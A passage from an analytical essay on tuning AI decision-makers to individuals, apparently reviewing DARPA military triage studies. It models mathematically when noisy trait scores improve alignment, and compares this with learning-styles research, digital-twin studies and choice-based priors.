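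It also doesn't show that individual tuning was the reason. The baseline was an untuned language model, which may decide differently from nearly all medics. Suppose medics' scores for merit focus average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the baseline behaves like someone with a score of 0.7. An AI set to the medics' average would be off by 0.08 on average, and the baseline by 0.4. Most of the benefit of tuning would then come from making the AI resemble medics in general. McVay and colleagues report that the difference in alignment between the tuned and baseline AIs was larger than the variation in people's attribute scores, which suggests that something like this may have happened. A comparison with an AI set to the average medic would show whether individual tuning mattered.

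### Virtual reality and the British trials

McVay and colleagues also tested whether the measured attributes predict behavior in a more realistic setting. Participants moved freely through a virtual-reality emergency and decided whom to approach and treat. Their earlier scores predicted how they tagged casualties for urgency, the order in which they treated them, how close they stayed to them, whom they evacuated and how they reacted to a threat.

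This is the program's most direct evidence that an attribute measured at a desk carries over to conditions closer to the field. But the slides don't report effect sizes, so the effects could be too small to be useful for tuning. Both tests are also about triage, so the result supports using triage questions to predict triage behavior but doesn't show whether the same scores would predict decisions in another domain.

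Dstl used a similar design in its October 2025 trials with British military medics in Colchester and at Brize Norton. The trials covered merit focus, affiliation focus, and quality and quantity of life. Participants made decisions at a desktop computer and then in virtual reality, and reviewed the decisions of a "medic" that was in fact an AI. Dstl's March 2026 announcement describes the trials but gives no results. The results could show whether the findings hold for medics from another country with different training.

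Hiding that the decision-maker is an AI lets researchers separate the effect of alignment from people's opinions about AI. But medics in the field would know it was an AI, which could raise or lower their trust. In one experiment, people preferred that humans make life-and-death decisions, while in another they were more willing to delegate to an AI.

### Agreement without a trait

Other studies from the program support the same conclusion. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (published online October 2025) reports two studies. In the first, which used a mass-casualty scenario, people trusted decision-makers more when their attributes were similar to people's own, and this held for each of six attributes. The second used more realistic medical details and two kinds of AI, and alignment again predicted trust and willingness to use the AI. An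 earlier conference paper, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* by Summerville, Marti and colleagues (2025), introduced the approach.

Studies have repeatedly found a link between alignment and trust, but it is less clear that the attributes cause the trust. An AI with Ortiz's attributes also tends to make the choices Ortiz would make, and people may simply trust anyone who chooses as they do.

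A pilot study by Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, supports this simpler explanation. They recruited 263 civilians without medical training, 45 through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk and 218 through Reddit. Each participant chose between two casualties and then saw the choice of a decision-maker in a similar case. For example, both cases might include a child who would have a better quality of life after treatment, but with different injuries in each case. The researchers measured no traits and scored alignment as 1 if the decision-maker chose the same kind of casualty as the participant, and 0 otherwise.

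Alignment still predicted trust. Among participants who could click a button to open an explanation, alignment multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. If someone had a 50 percent chance of giving a high rating to a decision-maker who disagreed with them, the chance would be about 65 percent for one who agreed. The table compares the correlations with those for the military medical staff.

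| Who gave the ratings | What alignment meant | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| 63 military medical staff | Similarity on one measured attribute | 0.22 |
| 64 military medical staff | Similarity on several measured attributes | 0.23 |
| 45 civilians from Mechanical Turk | The same choice in a similar case | 0.22 |
| 218 civilians from Reddit | The same choice in a similar case | 0.15 |

The studies differ in their participants, scenarios and questions, so the similar numbers could be a coincidence. The link among civilians is also partly circular, because the trust survey included statements about whether the decision-maker's approach matched the participant's own. But the pilot shows that a link of about this size can arise when researchers record only whether two choices agree.

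Smith and colleagues also tested whether explanations increase trust. Participants who saw no explanations gave somewhat lower ratings, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). The paper suggests that explanations work best when people already agree with the AI, but its main analysis found no significant evidence of this.

Shared attributes and shared choices don't always go together, so researchers could separate their effects on trust. An AI that chooses at random has a 34 percent chance of agreeing with Ortiz on at least four of six two-option cases, and an AI with Ortiz's priorities may disagree with Ortiz on several because it judges the injuries differently. After rating the AIs, Ortiz could decide the same cases. Researchers could then compare AIs that agreed with Ortiz equally often but differed in how closely they matched Ortiz's attributes. If Ortiz trusts the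 closer match more, matching the attribute adds to trust beyond the effect of shared choices. If not, developers could leave out the attribute and match Ortiz's choices directly.

### Trust and good decisions

Even a strong link between alignment and trust would not show that the AI decides well. Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, trust and trusting behavior in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. An AI is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. The DARPA studies measured people's trust and their stated willingness to delegate in simulations, where bad decisions could not harm real casualties.

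*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person should weigh an AI's values against its accuracy and its "reach", the actions available to it. Suppose one AI always shares Hale's priorities but misjudges the injuries in 20 percent of cases, while another shares Hale's priorities in 95 percent of cases and misjudges the injuries in 5 percent. The first gets both the priorities and the injuries right in 80 percent of cases and the second in about 90 percent (0.95 × 0.95), so Hale should delegate to the second. But if Hale tends to misjudge the same injuries as the first AI, the first will agree with Hale more often, and Hale may trust it more.

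Tuning an AI to one person can also spread that person's prejudices. Cohn and colleagues warn that an AI tuned to a medic with a strong preference for quality of life might give low priority to patients with severe disabilities. They recommend that official medical standards limit how far tuning can go.

Affiliation focus shows why such limits are necessary. If a comrade and a stranger have equally urgent injuries, a medic who treats the comrade first may break no rule. But if the stranger's injuries are more urgent, the First Geneva Convention requires the medic to treat the stranger first. An AI tuned to a medic who would still treat the comrade first could get a high alignment score, and the medic's full trust, for breaking that rule.

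## When tuning to a noisy score beats not tuning

DARPA's sixth premise is that a tuned AI serves a person better than an untuned one. The fairest comparison is with an AI set to the average medic, because that requires no measurement of Ortiz. Whether tuning works better depends mainly on two numbers: how reliable Ortiz's score is, and how closely the tendency it measures matches Ortiz's tendency in the decisions the AI will make.

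### The error of three policies

Each medic's tendency is expressed as a deviation from the average, in units that give true tendencies a variance of 1. For Ortiz, *M* is his true tendency when researchers measure it, *X* is his observed score, which is *M* plus random error, and *A* is his true tendency when the AI acts. The correlation between *M* and *A* across medics is *c*. The score's reliability, *r*, is the share of the variance in *X* that comes from *M*, so *X* has a variance of 1/*r*.

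Developers set the AI to *w* × *X*, where the weight *w* determines how far the AI follows the score. If *A* also has a variance of 1 and the errors are unrelated to anyone's tendency, the expected squared error is

average of (*wX* − *A*)² = *w*²/*r* − 2*wc* + 1

The first term is the variance of the settings and the last is the variance of the medics' tendencies. The middle term reduces the error to the extent that the settings and tendencies vary together.

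- An untuned AI ignores the score (*w* = 0), so its error is 1.
- An AI set to the raw score (*w* = 1) has an error of 1 + 1/*r* − 2*c*. This is below 1 only if *r* × *c* is more than one half.
- An AI set to a shrunken score uses a weight between 0 and 1. The error equals 1 at *w* = 0 and again at *w* = 2*rc*, and the curve between them is a parabola, so the lowest point is halfway, at *w* = *rc*. The error there is 1 − *rc*².

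The table uses a reliability of 0.71, the figure for the original Maximization Scale. The lowest value of *c*, 0.40, comes from the invented example about medics in different situations. The last column assumes bell curves.

| *c* | Untuned error | Raw-score error | Best weight | Shrunken-score error | Medics for whom the shrunken setting is closer than the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 71% |
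| 0.8 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 64% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.61 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 56% |

At *c* = 0.4, tuning to the raw score makes the AI considerably worse than treating everyone alike. A better questionnaire wouldn't fix this, because even a perfectly reliable raw score does worse than no tuning whenever *c* is below 0.5. Shrinking the score for measurement noise alone isn't enough either, since the resulting weight of 0.71 still gives an error of 1.14. If Ortiz scores one point above average, the AI should move only 0.28 points.

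With the right weight, tuning never does worse on average than not tuning, but the gain can be tiny. At an error of 0.89, the tuned AI's typical miss is only 6 percent smaller than the untuned AI's, and for 44 percent of medics the average would have been closer.

Any difference between the measured tendency and the one that matters lowers *c*, whether it comes from the passage of time, a change of situation or a questionnaire about the wrong trait. Among Zhu and colleagues' students, for example, maximizing in one domain correlated with maximizing in another at about 0.54 on average, after correction for noise. With *c* at 0.54 and *r* at 0.71, the raw score would again do worse than not tuning, and the shrunken score would have an error of 0.79.

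Raising *c* is usually worth more of the developers' effort than raising *r*, because *c* is squared in the formula for the shrunken score. If *r* is 0.71 and *c* is 0.4, a flawless questionnaire (*r* = 1) would reduce the error from 0.89 to 0.84. Raising *c* to 0.6 by writing questions closer to the AI's task would instead reduce it to 0.74.

### When the assumptions fail

Squared error is a reasonable measure because the harm from a wrong cutoff grows roughly with the square of the error. Suppose Ortiz would treat the worse-hurt casualty whenever some balance of considerations is above 0.5, and the AI uses 0.6. They disagree only when the balance lies between those values, and these are close calls in which the AI's choice is only slightly worse by Ortiz's standards. If the AI used 0.7, it would get about twice as many cases wrong and the average mistake would be twice as bad, so the total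 harm would be about four times as great. This reasoning fails when the options are so far apart that a small error can reverse every choice.

The assumption of equal variances matters more. Medics who follow a strict protocol in the field may differ from one another only half as much there as at a desk. Even a perfect score with *c* = 1 would then exaggerate how unusual each medic is, and an AI set to the raw score would do no better than one set to the average. Developers would need to halve the score's weight to correct for this.

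The comparison also assumes that the untuned AI is set to the average medic, which may not be true of McVay and colleagues' baseline language model. If a model's setting is one standard deviation from the average, its error is 1 + 1² = 2. An AI tuned to raw scores would beat that model even at *c* = 0.4, though it would lose to one set to the average.

Errors in one direction may do more harm. Suppose the setting is how much risk the AI accepts, and excess boldness does three times as much harm as the same amount of excess caution. Developers should then choose a setting that has only a 25 percent chance of being above Ortiz's true tendency. With bell curves, that setting is below the best estimate by about 0.67 times the typical error, which is a margin of 0.36 at *c* = 1, 0.63 at *c* = 0.4 and 0.67 for an untuned AI. The AI should therefore be more cautious when developers know less about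 Ortiz. This margin can matter more than the tuning. At *c* = 0.4, the expected harm is 1.50 for a tuned AI without the margin and 1.27 for an untuned AI with it. Using both reduces the expected harm only to 1.20.

Developers will be unsure about *r* and especially *c*. The best weight is then the average of *r* × *c* over the values they consider possible. If *c* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, the best weight is 0.71 × 0.5, or 0.36, which gives an expected error of 0.82. If they assume 0.8 and the truth is 0.2, the error is 1.23, which is worse than not tuning. Guessing low is safer, because half the best weight still brings three-quarters of the possible gain, while more than double does harm.

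Answering probes is also a burden. In the earlier example, where 40 probes had a reliability of 0.80, *n* probes have a reliability of *n*/(*n* + 10). Suppose answering each probe is as bad as adding 0.002 to the squared error. The best number of probes is then about 61 if *c* is 1, 47 if it is 0.8 and 18 if it is 0.4. In the last case, the net gain is only 0.07. If *c* is below 0.14, the burden of even the first probe outweighs its benefit.

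### When an imperfect match is good enough to delegate

Because a commander could also decide alone, a tuned AI's advantage over an untuned one isn't enough reason to hand over a decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* works out when handing over is rational, and the answer depends on how much the commander hands over.

A commander who would let an AI make any decision whatsoever needs it to match them almost perfectly. Even if the AI is certain to share the commander's values, the commander must trust its beliefs completely. This means that a commander who learns that the AI expects at least a certain number of survivors must come to expect at least that many too. If the values may differ, a commander who learns the AI's beliefs and values must also come to agree with it about which of any two actions is better. An AI tuned to a noisy score could hardly meet these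 requirements.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In the paper's example, a timid forecaster gives rain a 60 percent chance when it is certain to rain and a 40 percent chance when it is certain not to. A person who has no idea about the weather should let this forecaster decide whether to accept a bet on rain, whatever the bet's price, even though the forecaster will refuse some bets that are sure to win. Deciding alone, the person would do no better at any price and worse at some.

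For a known mix of decisions, a person can multiply the chance of each mistake by the harm it does, add up the results, and delegate if the AI's total is no higher than their own. In a hypothetical set of 100 triage decisions, Hale misjudges the injuries in 15, and each mistake does 10 units of harm, for a total of 150. A tuned AI misjudges only 5, for 50 units of harm, but departs from Hale's priorities in 12 close calls that do 2 units each, adding 24. The AI makes 17 mistakes to Hale's 15, but they do 74 units of harm instead of 150, so Hale should delegate.

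An AI may also have different options from the person it replaces. If it can query every hospital while Ortiz has one radio, even a poorly tuned AI may find the casualty a better place. The rule then has to count gains as well as losses. But wider access can make outcomes worse if it lets the AI take more harmful actions.

This weakens DARPA's argument that a commander will let an AI act unsupervised only if it is highly aligned with that commander. Commanders should require that of an AI with unlimited authority, but on a single well-defined task, an AI's greater accuracy can make up for a rough match to the commander. Accuracy can compensate less in DARPA's difficult decisions, where experts disagree even about the same facts, but it still helps because medics can misjudge injuries.

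The analysis assumes that both the person and the AI consistently maximize expected value, and the paper acknowledges that AI systems based on neural networks may not. Another formal model, in *Friend or Foe* (2025), includes an AI that helps choose which patients to treat, but that AI is either completely aligned or completely misaligned, while an AI tuned to a noisy score is always somewhere in between.

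### Why the evidence has to cross over

If developers knew *r* and *c*, they could use the formulas to calculate how much tuning would help. A more direct approach is to build different versions of the AI and test which people do better with each. Suppose researchers divide medics into cautious and bold groups, give each medic a cautious or a bold AI, and record the percentage of the AI's decisions that the medic endorses. The table shows two invented sets of results.

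| | First example: cautious AI | First example: bold AI | Second example: cautious AI | Second example: bold AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious medics | 80 | 60 | 85 | 60 |
| Bold medics | 55 | 75 | 75 | 70 |

If the two groups are equally large, medics with a matching AI endorse 77.5 percent of its decisions in both examples. Medics with the wrong AI endorse 57.5 percent in the first example and 67.5 percent in the second. In the second example, giving everyone the cautious AI would raise endorsement to 80 percent, so matching does harm there, even though matched medics endorse more decisions than mismatched ones.

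Only the first example has a crossover, meaning that each group does better with its own version. In *Learning Styles*, Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) required a crossover as evidence for a similar idea in education, that students learn more when teaching suits their style. They required researchers to sort students by style, randomly assign them to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. The best method for one group must then differ from the best method for another.

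One group may still outscore the other with both methods, since the comparison is within each group. As a possible exception, Pashler and colleagues accept that sorting might be worthwhile if one group benefits from a method and the other is unaffected, presumably because the method then need not be offered to people who gain nothing from it.

When a measure is weak, a crossover may go undetected or may not occur at all. Suppose developers offer an average AI and a version one standard deviation above average. The above-average version is better for the higher-scoring half of medics only if their true tendencies average more than 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. At *r* = 0.71, that average is 0.67 if *c* is 1, but only 0.27 if *c* is 0.4. When *c* is 0.4, the average AI is therefore better for both halves, even though the trait is real and the score predicts it.

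The correlation between alignment and trust in the DARPA studies doesn't establish a crossover. That correlation could arise if most medics were on the same side of an attribute and nearly everyone preferred the AI on that side.

### Decision-support systems and cognitive style

Half a century ago, researchers tried to tune decision-support systems, which give managers data and calculations to help them decide, to users' "cognitive style", meaning their habitual way of handling information. In 1977, *Cognitive and Personality Tests for the Design of Management Information Systems* proposed measuring users' cognitive styles, along with traits such as resistance to change, so that organizations would accept new systems more readily. *The Effect of Cognitive Style and Report Format on Task Performance* classified 403 people as more or less analytic by testing how well they found shapes hidden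 in larger figures, then had them work with five report formats.

The field soon had the same problem as research on maximizing. *On the Validity of the Analytic-Heuristic Instrument* replies to a critic who argued that a questionnaire used in a well-known series of experiments covered only part of the style it was supposed to measure. The critic also insisted that researchers report the reliability and validity of their questionnaires.

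In *Cognitive Style as a Basis for MIS and DSS Designs: Much ADO About Nothing?*, Huber (1983) concluded that the existing research was an unsatisfactory basis for design guidelines and that further research was unlikely to provide a better one. He advised managers to "maintain a healthy skepticism" toward anyone who wanted to design a system around a paper-and-pencil test of style.

In his reply, *Cognitive Style and DSS Design*, Daniel Robey accepted both conclusions about guidelines but saw a use for cognitive style in developing a system. A designer who knows that people think differently might, for example, ask users how they want to see the data instead of assuming they share the designer's preferences. That use doesn't require a score accurate enough to determine any of the system's settings.

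Huber's prediction held for decades. *Research issues of internet-integrated cognitive style* (2012) reports that the topic had lost researchers' attention "because of the lack of usable results", though it argues for reviving it because people now make so many decisions online. One obstacle is now smaller, because developers can change a language model's behavior with an instruction, whereas in 1983 every additional version of a system required more programming.

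### Learning styles

Education researchers have tested matching far more often. A teacher might give diagrams to a "visual learner" and text to a "verbal learner". Pashler and colleagues cite a review that counted 71 schemes for classifying learners, and accept that students' preferences are real and fairly repeatable. Yet they found only one study that arguably showed the crossover they were looking for, and had little confidence in it.

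In that study, Robert Sternberg and colleagues gave gifted high school students psychology classes that emphasized analytical, creative or practical thinking. Students whose class matched their strongest ability did better on two of three kinds of assessment. But only about a third of the 324 students had one ability that stood out enough for this comparison. The researchers excluded outliers without explaining why and did not report the original scores for each group. Pashler and colleagues mention another possible crossover in a 1990 study of software training, but Ruble and Stout argued that its measure of learning style had "very poor psychometric properties".

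The better experiments found no benefit from matching instruction to the learner. Laura Massa and Richard Mayer wrote an electronics lesson with help screens in either words or pictures. Students' stated preferences predicted which kind of help they chose, but students who received their preferred kind did not learn more. This held for nearly 20 measures of style and ability. David Cook and colleagues also found no benefit from matching among 123 doctors in training. Like the electronics students, medics in the DARPA studies could prefer an AI that resembles them without making better use of it.

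Sorting students by skill has worked somewhat better than sorting them by style. Aimee Callender and Mark McDaniel put questions into a textbook chapter. Students who had trouble forming a coherent picture of a text learned more about the points the questions covered. Students who were good at forming one gained nothing on those points and learned less about the rest of the chapter. Other studies of ability and teaching methods gave mixed results. This suggests that a medic's skill may be a better guide to what help an AI should offer than the medic's decision style.

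More recent evidence appears more favorable to learning styles. A meta-analysis of 21 studies with 1,712 learners found that matching teaching to learning styles improved results by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough for the average matched student to outscore about 62 percent of unmatched students. However, only five of the studies met the meta-analysis's quality standards, and only 11 of the 42 outcomes (26 percent) showed at least two groups doing better with matched teaching.

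The count of crossovers is even less impressive than it looks, because it included any difference above zero. If matching made no difference and each of two groups was equally likely to come out slightly ahead or behind, both would come out ahead 25 percent of the time. The expected figure is lower if one method is better for everyone, so some of the crossovers may still be real. The second example, with the cautious and bold AIs, would produce this pattern of an average benefit without a consistent crossover.

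Other reviews have found less benefit from matching teaching to learning styles. Hattie and O'Leary combined 17 meta-analyses and found an average benefit of 0.04 standard deviations, according to Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025). Studies that only correlated learning styles with achievement found an average correlation of 0.24, but many of them confused styles with learning strategies, which students can be taught. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that reviews evidence for schools, found no studies of learning styles that met its criteria when it last updated its review, in October 2025.

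Some benefit from matching is more plausible when an AI decides for Ortiz than it was in the classroom, because Ortiz's priorities are part of what makes a decision right. A student's preferred method is only a means to learning, and an exam can show whether it worked. This argument applies better to values than to effort-saving habits. The best AI for someone who searches little may be one that searches more, just as Pashler and colleagues allow that visual learners might learn more from words.

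A fair test would give each medic three AIs in random order, without saying which is which. One would be tuned to that medic, one would be tuned to another medic, and one would be set to the average. All three would decide the same cases, and the medic would later judge their decisions. Tuning is worth doing only if the AI tuned to the medic beats the average one, because beating the AI tuned to another medic shows only that the wrong setting is worse than the right one.

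The number of medics such a test needs depends heavily on *c*. Suppose researchers could observe each medic's tendency in the field without error and used the best-shrunken scores at *r* = 0.71. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit over the average AI, they would need about 30 medics if *c* is 1, about 55 if it is 0.8 and about 260 if it is 0.4. The 64 medical staff in McVay and colleagues' results would be enough in the first two cases but far too few in the third.

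## Matching an AI to a person's own choices instead of a trait score

To tune an AI with a trait score, developers reduce Ortiz's answers to a number and use it to predict Ortiz's choices. They could instead predict Ortiz's next decision directly from earlier decisions, an interview or written instructions. This method doesn't require them to identify a trait, so it doesn't depend on DARPA's first premise, that an attribute is one thing. But developers still have to show that the information predicts choices Ortiz hasn't made yet.

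A record of choices can keep details that a score averages away. It might show that Ortiz treats the worse-hurt casualty first when evacuation is close, and the one more likely to survive when it is hours away. An interview can add Ortiz's reasons, and an instruction such as "look for other casualties before you start treatment" can cover cases that have never come up. Developers can give all of this to a language model as text and tell it to answer as Ortiz would. Researchers call such an imitation a digital twin, and have tested twins mostly on surveys and psychology experiments, not on triage.

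### Two hours of interview and a two-week retest

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes AI twins of 1,052 US adults. An automated voice interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, and did both again two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and had it predict how that person would answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

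The original 2024 version reported 85 percent. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this is the share of answers that the twins matched divided by the share of their own answers that people repeated two weeks later, not the matched share alone.

Researchers divide a model's accuracy by the person's retest consistency because people don't always give the same answers twice. If someone answers the same questions twice and repeats 80 percent of the answers, nobody should expect a model to match all of them. A model that matches 68 percent gets a score of 0.68 / 0.80, or 0.85.

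This ratio can make a model look better than it is. Suppose that on a typical question, 60 percent of people give the most common answer. A program that always guesses that answer uses no information about Ortiz, yet it scores 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. This guess falls 20 percentage points short of people's own consistency, and the model that scores 0.85 makes up only 8 of those points, or 40 percent of the gap.

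A model can also score above 1. If Ortiz chooses the more survivable casualty in 90 percent of similar cases, two of Ortiz's choices agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always predicts the more survivable casualty is right 90 percent of the time, so it scores 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82).

A later version of the paper by Park and colleagues, which uses twins that run on Claude Opus 5.5, reports the plain percentages. The table shows the twins' scores both ways.

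| What the model used | Answers matched | Divided by retest | Share of the gap between common answer and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

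Rich personal data clearly helped. Demographic facts hardly improved on predicting the most common answer, and neither did a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves (59.7 percent). Some of the interviews' success comes from looking up answers, because participants had already answered about one in ten of the questions in them.

The economic games, in which people decide how much money to share or whether to cooperate, gave a different result. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins given interviews and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. When people played the games again, their choices differed from their original ones by only 0.21, so they had consistent habits that the twins failed to capture. The games may be the better guide to how a medic's twin would perform, because triage decisions are choices rather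 than opinions.

### Five hundred answers per person

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions each, including the six-statement maximizing scale by Nenkov and colleagues. They built an AI twin of each person from most of that person's answers and tested it on the rest, which came from 17 tasks such as classic experiments on biases in judgment. Near misses earned partial credit, so a twin that answered 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scored 0.83 out of 1.

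The twins scored 72 percent and people's own retest scored 82 percent, a ratio of 0.88. But random guessing scored 59 percent, a ratio of 0.72. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, later made the comparison that matters most for tuning. They found that a program that gives everyone the average of other people's answers matched people better than their own twins did. It reached 92.6 percent of retest accuracy, compared with 89.0 percent for the twins in the same calculation.

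For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job. The correlations in the table compare people with one another on the same question, so a model can't raise them just by predicting the most common answer for everyone.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
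|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Nothing, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using a person's answers to two and a half hours of questions improved an AI twin's accuracy by 0.002 over using demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The answers did improve the correlation, but with a correlation of about 0.20, a twin correctly predicts which of two people will give the higher answer only about 56 percent of the time.

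The same study found that a summary a tenth as long as the raw answers did about as well. The summary replaced the 44 personality questions, for example, with five trait scores. In tests by Toubia and colleagues, a summary lowered accuracy from 72 to 68 percent. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 members of a German survey panel and also found that a plain list of past questions and answers beat a written summary for all three models tested. Trait scores and other summaries can therefore save space, but there is little sign that they predict better than the answers they are based on.

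### Why so much personal data adds so little

A model can reproduce the average and spread of people's answers without any information about individuals. Shuffling its predictions among the participants would change neither the average nor the spread. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that digital twins could reproduce the average effect of an experiment while giving little information about who differed from the average. That may be enough for market research, but Ortiz wants an AI that makes the same choices Ortiz would.

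Ahn and colleagues measured where the information about individuals is. They subtracted the average answer to each question and used the Twin-2K-500 retest to divide what remained into three parts:

- 39 percent was noise, which changed from one occasion to the next.
- 6 percent was a general tendency to answer all kinds of questions higher or lower than other people.
- 55 percent was specific to the person and the question, and stable.

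This resembles the division of medics' choices into a general tendency, a person-by-situation pattern and noise. Traits may account for more than 6 percent, because the questions covered many unrelated subjects. A trait such as risk aversion would affect only some of them, and its effects would count toward the 55 percent.

The twins recovered about a tenth of that specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent, so most of what the twins missed was not noise. They did much better on ten questions about government policies, where party and ideology help predict the answers, than on 29 questions about other subjects. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that interviews helped with social attitudes but not with economic games. It may also explain why Kinzinger and Hartmann's best model reached a correlation of 0.59, since a panel that asks about work,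 family and household will often include questions closely related to the one being predicted.

Better models may not be enough. Peng and colleagues got no improvement over GPT-4.1 from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and the interviews did not improve even Claude Opus 5.5's results in the economic games. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports a similar result for a large collection of psychology experiments, where describing a participant to a model had only a minor effect on how well it predicted that person's behavior.

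Learning from other people's choices looks more promising. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to how other participants with similar records had answered each question. It explained 15 percent of the variation around the average answers in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5 percent for the twins. Applying this to triage would mean giving the same probes to many medics and using their choices to interpret Ortiz's.

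The newest system combines both approaches with trait measurement. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Chiron, to estimate a person's scores on 109 psychological constructs and to predict answers the researchers had withheld, using the same record of that person for both. Across 29 areas of behavior, its average accuracy in predicting individuals was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. This comparison can't show whether the trait scores helped, because the other models also lacked Chiron's training on answers from nearly 200,000 records.

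### A trait score as a starting guess

Developers can start with a person's trait score and follow the person's recorded choices wherever the two disagree.

Suppose that after finding an acceptable apartment, people keep searching 55 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across people. Hale's maximizing score is one standard deviation above average, and maximizing scores correlate at 0.30 with how often people keep searching. The best guess for Hale is then 55 + 0.30 × 15.5, or about 60 percent.

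Statisticians call such a starting guess a prior and express its strength as a number of observations. The strength depends on how much people with the same score still differ:

strength = guess × (1 − guess) / variance − 1

A correlation of 0.30 leaves 91 percent of the variance unexplained, or 0.91 × 0.155² = 0.0219. The strength of the guess is therefore 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.0219 − 1, or about 10. The guess counts as much as if developers had seen Hale keep searching in 6 cases out of 10.

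If Hale then keeps searching in only 4 of 12 real cases, the developers add the two sets of counts:

(6 + 4) / (10 + 12) = 45 percent

After 40 such choices in 120, the estimate would be 35 percent, and the starting guess would hardly matter.

Most of the strength of 10 doesn't come from Hale's score. The population average of 55 percent is already worth about 9 observations. Starting from that average, the estimate after 12 choices would have been 43 percent instead of 45. We can calculate the value of any score in the same way. A score that correlates at *r* with people's true tendencies leaves 1 − *r*² of the variance, while *n* observed choices leave 9/(9 + *n*) of it on average. Setting these equal gives

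number of choices the score is worth = 9 × *r*² / (1 − *r*²)

| Correlation between the score and the true tendency | Observed choices it is worth |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 16 |

So in this example, developers learn about as much from a questionnaire with a correlation of 0.30 as from watching Hale choose once. A twin's prediction can also serve as the starting guess, but the twins in the study by Peng and colleagues would be less informative than one choice, even after correcting their correlation for noise in people's answers. If people differed less, the questionnaire and the twins would each be equal to more choices, because a single choice would then reveal less about how one person differs from the rest.

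Peng and colleagues also describe a twin in these terms, with the untuned language model as the prior and the personal data as the evidence. The twins' answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they conclude that twins stay too close to the untuned model. Low variation is a fault in twins meant to represent a population, but predictions about one person should stay close to the average when the evidence is weak. At a correlation of 0.20, the best predictions would vary 0.20 times as much as people's answers, while the twins varied about 0.63 times as much. Developers should therefore shrink a twin's departures from the average to roughly a third of their size, and start from the average human answer instead of the model's own.

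### When past choices mislead

Choices are noisy too, as the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues showed. Counting many choices reduces this problem, but only if the person hasn't changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a way to tell noise from change. Participants judged kidney cases in five sessions, and six of the cases appeared twice in every session. Someone who answers the same case differently within one session is probably undecided or careless, while someone who is consistent within each session but answers differently between sessions has probably changed their mind.

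A person's choices also depend on the situation. In the earlier example about medics, true tendencies in two situations correlated at 0.40. By the same formula, even an unlimited record of choices in one situation would predict a medic's tendency in the other less well than two choices made there. Replacing a trait score with raw choices therefore doesn't remove the dependence on situation, but it does let developers see which situations the record covers.

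A person may also disown some of their choices. Toubia and colleagues asked about a vaccine that carries a 5 percent chance of death but prevents a flu with a 10 percent chance of death. About 45 percent of people refused it, compared with 4 percent of their twins. If a person would accept the vaccine after thinking about the numbers, an AI that copies the refusal copies a mistake. But another person may refuse because they believe causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and a twin that accepts the vaccine has misjudged that person's values. The refusal looks the same in both cases, so, as with apartment searches, developers need to know the goal behind a habit before they decide whether an AI should copy it.

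The hardest objection is that a person may have made no choices in rare emergencies. A commander, for example, may never have had fifty casualties and one surgeon. The AI would then have only its starting guess, so a trait score used to set that guess would have the most influence where researchers have had the least chance to test it. Simulated emergencies can supply some choices, as DARPA's probes already do. If the population average counts as much as 9 observations, a medic would have to answer 9 probes about one kind of emergency for their own choices to count equally, and 90 probes to cover ten kinds. Developers could reduce that number by leaving out emergencies in which nearly all medics agree.

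### Asking the person

When the estimate is uncertain, an AI can ask. If Hale keeps searching 45 percent of the time, an AI that always stops will be wrong in 45 percent of cases. Suppose a wrong choice does 10 units of harm and a question costs Hale 1 unit of time and attention. Asking is worthwhile when

chance of a wrong choice × harm > cost of asking

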